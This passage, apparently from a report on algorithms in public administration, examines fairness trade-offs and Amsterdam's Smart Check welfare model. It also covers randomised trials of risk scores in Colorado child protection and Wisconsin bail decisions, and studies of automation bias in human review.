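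They also show more generally that relative gaps can become very large when help is very scarce. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, the first group's chance is 40 times as high. If both rates rise by one percentage point, it is about 20 times as high, though the absolute gap is still 39 points. The model is deliberately simple, and the 70/30 split was arbitrary. It also doesn't show that strict ranking is wrong, since reserving places for single adults means housing fewer families. But a better risk score would not remove the gap, because the agency creates it by deciding to put families first.

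### Why fairness measures conflict

Two districts with different rates of incorrect claims have already shown that equal meaning for a flag can rule out equal treatment of honest claimants. The general relationship, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017, takes only a few steps to derive. Take a group with base rate *b*. The program catches a share *c* of the real cases, and a share *v* of its flags are right. True flags then make up *bc* of the whole group. For every true flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false ones. Dividing the false flags by the honest part of the group, 1 − *b*, gives

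false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

If two groups have the same *c* and *v* but different *b*, their false-positive rates must differ unless every flag is right. The same conflict can arise between groups not defined by race. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups.

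An office can equalise false-positive rates by giving each group its own threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false-positive rate to the first group's 26.9%. This change wrongly flags more people in the second group and helps nobody in the first. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution by separating the score from the flag. The score can mean the same risk in every group while the yes-or-no flags have equal error rates, though a flag then means different things in different groups.

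Which fairness measure should take priority depends on the action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention, where each false positive is a person wrongly locked up. This seems sensible, but it means that a fairness test done for one action may not be good enough if the office attaches a harsher action to the same score.

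Somebody must also choose which groups to compare. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited five years of shortlisting at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search for candidates on a commercial platform. Men and women were about equally likely to be shortlisted overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries women's chance was only 79% of men's. The records included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The data lacked qualifications and work experience, so the audit could not establish how much of the gap between men and women was due to discrimination. The agency could not have found out by itself either, because it kept no record of the search terms its staff chose or of the people the platform left out, and the vendor did not disclose how the platform ranks candidates.

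### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to make these choices well. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually replace the caseworker in this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

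The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality, age or postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that the city admitted this label was open to subjective interpretation. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

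That threshold was probably less cautious than it looks. If a score of 0.56 were a real probability, the threshold would imply that a wrongful investigation is slightly worse than a missed case. But more than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. If the training cases were split evenly, 7% of real applications deserved investigation and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean a real probability of about 9%. A 9% threshold makes sense only if a missed case is about ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation. This calculation is rough, because the 7% measures what caseworkers flagged and not what was truly wrong, but it agrees with Lighthouse Reports' judgement that the threshold was too low.

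The city consulted its data protection officer, the firm Deloitte and others, who approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to it, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was disproportionate. In response, the designers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

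They had defined fairness as an equal "false positive share" across groups, meaning the number of people wrongly flagged in a group as a share of everyone in that group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All flags, as a share of applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
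| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows bias against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the sample deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. The measures were bound to conflict because these base rates differ, and the base rates themselves depend on the subjective label.

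The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the team reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it counted non-Western applicants for less and Western applicants for more, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This almost closed the gap in how likely each group was to be wrongly flagged, but the gap in the share of each group's flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

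The pilot ran on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, there was no automated decision-making. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. That was accurate about the final decision, but the model now determined which applicants were flagged as suspicious.

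Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved one. It also found that the bias had reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others. The city, however, reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

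Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is easier to check because it published its data, but the data came from the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which would have left the city with no parallel results for comparison. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. If a model wrongly flagged 88 of 800 men and 107 of 800 women, it would wrongly flag women 22% more often, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

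The project manager wanted perhaps another year of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to using caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. One of the model's designers described this as "a bit like no decision". The register entry lists the algorithm as out of use, but still includes the claim that it can pick out suspect applications better than staff can.

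*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems for features that enable authoritarian practices, including Smart Check alongside Chinese and Russian surveillance systems. Smart Check is an odd member of that group because the city released the model to journalists, and an alderman accountable to the council shut it down. But council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to launch, after officials had worked on the model for years.

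### Which problems officials see

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and urged it to stop the project, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who qualify for welfare but never apply. The city had decided to look for fraud before it made any other choice in the project, and no bias test could show whether that decision was right.

Cordella and Gualdi (2026), in *AI public value creation*, make a more general argument from Peru, where the state uses a system called SISFOH to assess household poverty and decide who can receive support. They argue that such a system redefines the problem it is supposed to help solve. Officials turn poverty into standard data and classes, defend the result as objective because a computer produced it, and lose the freedom to adapt to cases that do not fit the classes. Cordella and Gualdi call the outcome "algorithmic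 public value lock-in", in which one contestable definition of who deserves help becomes part of infrastructure that is difficult to change democratically.

If a register records the materials of a family's house but not last month's wages, a family with brick walls whose earner has just lost a job will not count as poor, and the ministry's statistics will show no rise in poverty. Paper forms have the same defect, and Peru is a single case, so the evidence for lock-in is suggestive at best. Registers probably differ from paper forms more in how much comes to depend on their definition of poverty. Amsterdam could drop Smart Check quickly because no other service used it. A ministry that changes the definition of "poor" in a national register changes it for every programme that relies on the register, and some families will lose support as a result. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state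 sees*, a summary of the study, concludes that governments need not avoid AI but should keep such systems open to revision and democratic challenge.

De Zwart's alternative would be harder to build than a fraud score. Amsterdam had thousands of finished investigations to learn from for the fraud score, but for the alternative it would first have to find some of the people who never applied.

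## What officials do when they are given a score

Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check seems to have had no comparison group. In a randomised trial, officials see a score only for cases chosen at random, and the other cases form the comparison group. If outcomes in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the score made the difference.

If scores aid human judgement, officials with a score should do better than officials without one. They should also do better than the score alone, since otherwise accuracy gives little reason to keep them. Trials in child protection and bail hearings have directly tested whether a score helps. But no score decided cases alone in those trials, so any comparison with full automation rests on estimates.

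### A child-protection trial in Colorado

The best evidence for the aid view comes from a large county in Colorado. When somebody reports that a child may be at risk, a team of about five social workers reads the report, looks up the family's history and decides whether to send an investigator, which it does in about 30% of cases. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested what happened when the teams could also consult a score. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, covered 4,681 children and randomly varied which families' scores the teams could see.

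The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, a proxy for serious harm. The likelihood is below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. Most of the score's predictive power comes from the family's earlier dealings with child protection, which the workers could look up themselves. The score does not use the new allegation. Managers encouraged but did not require the teams to consult the score, and the teams' notes show that they consulted it at least 73% of the time.

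Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100, which narrowly misses the usual standard of 5 in 100. The researchers' main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a result that just meets the standard. That difference is about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not.

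Grimon and Mills had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not this way of combining them. All six became less common, though none of the declines was statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. The most striking result, a 60% fall in the share of children in the worst 1% of the index, also came from a test that was not registered. But a temporary fault hid the score for 11% of the children in the group meant to have it, and those children fared about as badly as the control group, as would be expected if the score was responsible for the improvement.

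Teams that could see the score made better choices about which children to investigate, but they did not simply follow it. They sent out no more investigators than before. Whether or not they could see the score, teams were hardly more likely to investigate a child with a high score than one with a low score. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the team had the score, though this result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group.

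A score can improve decisions without making teams more likely to visit high-scoring families, because teams must decide whether a visit now would help, and the score does not measure that. A family might score 19 because of reports about a father who has since moved out, or because an investigator visited three months ago and would learn little from another visit. Grimon and Mills found that teams with the score wrote more about custody, siblings and what had changed in the family. The gains were almost entirely in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

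Their explanation is that the score spared workers from piecing together a long history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. The researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number reminded the teams to think about the family's history. If so, a one-line reminder on the screen might have had some of the same effect without a model.

The results on inequality are much weaker than those on harm. In the control group, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls had worse outcomes than other children. The estimates suggest that the score cut these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the study reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how they had used their statistical software. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring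 children, and this difference largely disappeared when teams had the score. But the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

This is one trial in one mostly white county, and the tool's main developer helps lead the research programme it belongs to. A trial of a similar tool elsewhere (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2022) was disrupted by the pandemic and could not detect effects on children's health. The Colorado result is still stronger evidence than exists for most decision-support systems, because it measures what happened to the children rather than only whether officials liked the tool or agreed with it.

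### Whether the score could have decided alone

The trial could not include a group in which the score alone determined whether a family was investigated. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has a low score because it has no history. The law also forbids an investigation when the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect, however high the score.

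Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the outcome. They ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed a purely automatic rule would investigate the top 30%, the same share that the workers investigated. They then compared the rule's selections with the workers' decisions.

| Workers' decision | Automatic rule | Harm assumed under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What hospitals recorded |
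| Leave alone | Leave alone | What hospitals recorded |
| Investigate | Leave alone | What hospitals recorded, as if the visit had made no difference |
| Leave alone | Investigate | What hospitals recorded, minus an assumed benefit from a visit |

The third row favours the rule, since some of those children would presumably have come to more harm without a visit. Nobody knows how large the benefit in the last row is, so the researchers tried a range of values. For realistic values, children did slightly better when workers had the score than under the automatic rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

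This evidence is much weaker than the trial's. Random assignment made the trial's two groups similar, and hospitals recorded outcomes for both. The comparison between the workers and the rule depends entirely on cases where they disagree, and the paper assumes the outcomes of those cases. The assumptions favour the rule, so it is informative that the rule did not come out ahead. But this does not show that the rule would have done worse, and the abstract's claim that workers with the score would outperform automation is too confident.

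The estimate also applies only to this score, which doesn't take the allegation into account. A system that used the report of the call might produce quite different decisions. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that better data could in principle produce an algorithm that outperforms the workers.

The findings about whom an automatic rule would investigate are more reliable, because they depend only on the ranking. The rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. Families that have had more contact with social services tend to have higher scores, whatever the reason for the contact.

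A milder form of automation would make an investigation compulsory above a certain score, as Pittsburgh has done. In Colorado, teams that could not see the score did not investigate some children with the maximum score of 20, and those children later suffered serious harm, on average nearly 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. When teams could see the score, the average harm for such children was only 0.1 standard deviations above the mean. A compulsory rule might have helped teams without the score, but it would have added little for teams that had it. The fall from 0.6 to 0.1 also narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

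### A bail trial in Wisconsin

Results from Dane County, Wisconsin, give less support to the view that data-driven systems assist human judgement. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses the person's age and criminal record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A formula turns these results into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

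From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found little overall effect. The judge released 705 of 948 people without bail when the PSA was available, and 705 of 943 when it was not. As Grimon and Mills point out, this analysis covers only one judge, so it cannot show how judges in general respond.

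The totals were equal, but the judge released a slightly different group of people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations in the same cases, including those where the judge never saw the recommendation.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both for release without bail | 54.1% | 57.3% |
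| Judge and PSA both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA for bail, judge for release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA for release, judge for bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the PSA made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the judge still departed from it in roughly a quarter of cases. To test whether the extra agreement improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as correct if the person would have committed a new crime after release without bail, and as a false positive otherwise. But nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it.

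Randomisation helps solve this problem because the odd-numbered and even-numbered cases should contain about the same share of people who would not be arrested again if released without bail. If the judge releases more of these people when the PSA is available, the judge must be setting unnecessary bail for fewer of them. On Imai and colleagues' counts, 52.4% of people in the group without the PSA were released without bail and not arrested again, compared with 53.1% in the group with it. Unnecessary bail must have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points, which is far too small a change to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis found no significant change in unnecessary bail or in missed offenders.

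The researchers could only estimate a range for how well the PSA would have done alone. Where the judge released somebody for whom the PSA recommended bail, court records show whether bail would have been unnecessary. Where the judge set bail and the PSA recommended release, the records do not show how the person would have behaved if released, so they considered the best and worst possibilities. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the PSA, it would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge. They concluded that the judge was the better choice if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as failing to set bail for somebody who commits a new crime. At lower ratios, the evidence does not favour either.

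In an earlier version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also looked at other outcomes. The ratio was 1.63 for missed court dates but only 0.35 for violent crime, so the judge was preferable to the PSA even for somebody who thinks a missed violent offender is more than twice as bad as unnecessary bail. Because only about 5% of cases led to violent crime, most of the PSA's recommendations for bail were bound to be false positives by this measure, as with flags for rare fraud.

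Part of the reason the PSA performed poorly is that it was stricter than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases when the judge set it in about 25%. The county could correct that by raising the threshold in the formula without changing the scores. But strictness doesn't fully explain the result, because a tool that recommends so much more bail should miss fewer offenders, and the researchers found no clear sign that it did.

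Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, make the same decisions, and it too imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. Llama 3 is now well out of date, but a stronger model given the same inputs would still lack information that the judge had. Llama 3 was given only the information that goes into the PSA, whereas the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family.

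The 2025 paper used interim data and presents its results as an illustration of the method. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), had come out earlier and reported that the PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released without bail when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed new crimes. Missed court dates, violent crime, time in jail and racial fairness also did not change significantly.

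Danser and colleagues' best guess is that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. They also suspect that bail itself does little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way under either decision. If so, even perfect predictions could have improved behaviour in only a few cases.

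The comparison between judge and PSA counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime without it, even if they would also have committed the crime after paying bail. A judge could therefore become more accurate by this measure without preventing any crime.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The same split appears in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

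The comparison separates skill from leniency by holding the number of releases fixed. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 15 of them miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to only 13 such cases, the judge's overrides caused two more. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

These figures are again estimates, because every decision in the study involved both a judge and the algorithm. The researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so a lenient judge releases many people like those whom a strict judge detains. The behaviour of the people released by lenient judges therefore indicates what the others would have done. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several estimation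 methods and several definitions of misconduct, which makes the estimate more credible. The study covers October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's summary of it, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others and similar politics, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. The difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

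Weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants whose risk was low, a common human error that a fixed formula does not make.

The 90% figure is not a good reason for the city to ban overrides, because a ban would also stop the best judges from correcting the algorithm. Letting only those judges override it would be better in principle, but the city would have to track results over many cases to identify them, and defendants might reasonably object that their chance of an exception depended on which judge they drew. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the weaker judges to consider what the better ones do, especially defendants' finances, but it is not yet known whether that would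 work.

The finding that the Dane County judge outperformed the PSA is compatible with the finding that an algorithm outperformed most judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The Dane County judge may simply have been a good one. The tools were also different, and the PSA seems to have sorted people badly in Dane County. The comparisons differed too. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with a tool that recommended bail much more often than the judge imposed it. Some of the PSA's deficit would probably disappear if it had recommended bail as often as the judge imposed it.

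### Why a score helps some officials and not others

Officials improve on a score when they have relevant information and know that the score leaves it out. In Colorado, the workers had just read the allegation and knew that the score ignored it. Grimon and Mills cite a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which suggests that people and AI do better together where people have more expertise in the task and know where their advantage lies. But the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had information that the algorithm left out, and using it made their decisions worse.

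Officials may also have good reasons, unrelated to accuracy, to depart from a prediction. A Colorado team may understand a child's score of 2 and still investigate because the law requires it. Other reasons are less admirable. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal, with little change in misconduct. A court administrator who looked only at how often judges agreed with the algorithm might have mistaken the increase for greater trust in it.

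Discussion may have helped in Colorado, where the team had to decide unanimously. A worker who wanted to dismiss a high score would have had to persuade about four colleagues, while a bail judge decides alone. But the trial did not compare teams with individuals. Larger teams seemed to reduce some inequalities more, but they did not reduce harm detectably more, and team size was not random. The idea is plausible, but a trial that gave the same score to individuals and teams would test it much better.

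How a prediction is displayed also affects what officials decide. Judges in Kentucky already saw predictions of pretrial misconduct when the state added bail recommendations in June 2011, and *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the recommendations changed their decisions although the predictions stayed the same. Angelova and colleagues saw something similar in the mid-Atlantic city, where release rates dropped sharply at the score at which the recommendation switched from "release" to "detain", although defendants just above and just below that score pose nearly the same risk. The Colorado screen showed a number and the chance of foster care but recommended nothing, which probably made it easier for workers to treat the score as one fact among several.

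A benefit office that wants its officials to think about the cleaner's claim would therefore do better to show them "82 out of 100", with a note of what the score leaves out, than "refuse". Officials could still make bad decisions, but they would not be given a ready-made answer, which can encourage automation bias.

All these systems are simple by today's standards. The PSA uses nine factors, and the Colorado score comes from a form of regression that statisticians have used for decades. Newer AI systems can process a whole case file, including a police officer's statement or the notes of a call about a child, so they could use some of the information that gave the Colorado workers and the better judges their advantage. The older results may therefore overstate how much officials would add to a newer system's score, and understate how much a good system could help them.

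When the Colorado trial ended, the county made the score available for every child reported to it, and other agencies have since adopted similar tools. Grimon and Mills want longer studies because officials who rely on a tool for years may lose skills they had before. Workers in the trial had learned to piece together a family's history without a score, but new recruits may never have to learn this. The county also no longer has a control group it could use to check whether their decisions are getting worse.

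## When human review stops being a real check

A benefit office can require an official to sign every refusal and still leave the decision to a computer program. If officials sign whatever the program recommends, claimants get the same results as if it had decided alone. This can happen without anyone intending it, since an office may buy the program as an aid and keep all its old rules, yet find after a few years that officials hardly ever disagree with the recommendations.

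### Why officials stop disagreeing

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other information shows it to be wrong. An official may act on a wrong flag or overlook a problem because the program did not flag it. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were, as Green recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021).

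Some of the trust officials place in these programs is reasonable. If a program is right in 98 of 100 cases, an official who checks every case will rarely find anything wrong, and will probably begin to skim. Officials may therefore check a very accurate program less carefully than a mediocre one.

Lack of time can produce the same result even among officials who distrust the program. Suppose it flags 1,500 claims a day, and five officials each spend seven hours reviewing them. They have 84 seconds for each claim if they take no breaks and do nothing else. In that time an official can read a name, a score and a line of explanation, but can't compare a year of payslips with the tax records.

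If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the five officials can review 105 flags a day, or 7% of the total. If only 14% of flags are right, as in the earlier example of rare fraud, about 1,290 of the day's flags are wrong, and a proper review of a random 7% would catch about 90 of them. Reviewing every flag properly would take 72 officials, and an office that bought the program to save on staff is unlikely to hire them.

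Defaults make the shortage of time worse. When the screen opens with "refuse" already selected, an official can agree with one click but may have to write out reasons for disagreeing. If writing them takes ten minutes, one override uses up the time for seven other claims.

Officials may also run a greater personal risk by overriding the program than by agreeing with it. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that they may follow a computer's advice in order to reduce their own responsibility. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that an official who overrides the program and is wrong takes all the blame for ignoring an advanced tool, whereas one who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the program's good record.

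Suppose an official is blamed five times as much for wrongly overriding the program as for wrongly agreeing with it. If *q* is the chance that the program is wrong, overriding is safer for the official only when *q* > 5 × (1 − *q*), which is when *q* is above about 83%. An official who is 80% sure that a claimant is honest would still sign the refusal. Niu asserts the imbalance without testing it, and its size must vary between offices. Managers could reduce the imbalance by asking officials to justify some of their agreements as well as their overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions.

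Human review can also weaken more slowly, as staff lose skill. Green draws on Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". An agency installs a program because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the work the program has taken over. This is plausible, but Green offers no measurements of it from government offices.

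Finally, a program can control what the official sees. Officials who review only flagged claims can clear an honest claimant who was wrongly flagged, but they will never find a case the program missed. A summary can also hide relevant facts within a single file. If it lists a second adult with a wage at the cleaner's address but omits her letter explaining that a flood forced her sister to stay there, an official who reads the whole summary will still get her case wrong.

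### Measuring a recommendation's influence

An office can measure how much a program affects decisions by comparing how often officials act in similar cases when the program recommends action and when it does not. If they stop payments in 78% of cases with a recommendation to stop and 22% of similar cases without one, the recommendation has an effect of 56 percentage points. Zero would mean that the recommendation made no difference, and 100 would mean that officials followed it in every case.

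Similar cases are hard to find because the program recommends stopping payments where the facts look worse, and officials can see those facts too. An official who ignores the recommendation and reads every file carefully might stop payments in 78% of the flagged cases and 22% of the others simply because the flagged claims contain more errors. A colleague who barely opens the files and usually follows the recommendation could have the same figures. Both would agree with the program 78% of the time, so their agreement rates can't show which of them is deferring to it.

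Researchers can use random variation to distinguish the two, as in the trials of scores. If a lottery decided whether the screen recommended stopping payments on claims near the threshold, the careful official's gap would shrink to roughly zero, while her colleague's would stay large.

An office would struggle to justify randomly giving officials advice that it believed to be wrong about somebody's rent. The Colorado and Wisconsin trials avoided this problem by hiding the score or recommendation in some cases. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) instead built two models of similar accuracy to predict who would get into a selective American university, and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applicants. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Neither score was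 known to be worse, so the experiment did not knowingly put anyone at a disadvantage.

Officers admitted far more applicants with high scores than with low ones, apparently mostly because of what was in the applications rather than out of deference to the scores. When the models gave an applicant different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the likelihood of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

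This is good evidence against strong deference, but it does not rule out a modest effect. Only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed were admitted, and the margin of error includes an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The two scores also differed by an average of only 1.5 points across all applicants. The university had no threshold or pre-selected answer, and its officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, so the result may not carry over to a benefit office where "refuse" is already selected when the official opens the case.

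### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A program's strong influence on officials is not bad in itself, since the program may be right more often than they are. A good reviewer would follow the program except when it is wrong, so the most useful experiments measure how people respond to its errors.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, just over half of them students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants received a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit it unchanged, while others saw it already filled in and could change it. Those who could change it did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply rubber-stamping. But their predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for those who could not make changes.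 They changed 60% of the predictions with the largest errors and 64% of the rest, and the changes they made to the worst predictions were smaller than those they made to the others.

The participants had little chance of doing better. They saw only the nine facts about each pupil that the model had used, and they received no feedback on the accuracy of their earlier answers. The screen did not flag predictions that were far off. The results therefore apply more to reviewers who may override a prediction but have no separate information than to experienced officials with a full file.

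Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias by giving people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants. Where selective adherence does occur, it would be hard to spot in an office's records, because an official could override the algorithm often enough to look independent while still accepting errors that fit a prejudice.

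It may also matter whether officials see an algorithm's suggestion before or after forming their own view. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases, and wrong advice from a supposed AI system affected their judgements. Green reports that people can make better use of an algorithm if they have to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. In a benefit office, this would mean hiding the 82 until the official had read the cleaner's file, and 84 seconds is hardly enough time to do that.

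### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, let researchers study how child-protection workers respond to wrong risk scores, a test they could not ethically have arranged. Workers on the county's hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20. When the score for the risk that a child would enter foster care reached 18, the screen also labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the correct scores and compared both versions with the workers' decisions.

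Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They did better when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They also took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

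These workers resisted errors better than the participants in Zurich did. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this was partly because they heard the calls themselves and could open the county's original records, where the miscalculated facts were still correct. They also had time to check them, and had learned to do the job before the score existed.

The study leaves some doubt about how well the workers resisted the mistaken scores. They investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label, compared with about 45% of cases overall. Many of those cases were probably fairly serious, since most displayed scores were close to the correct ones. The errors were also not randomly assigned, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. But the workers did not follow the screen blindly, since they treated cases with the same displayed score differently.

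### Green's case against relying on oversight

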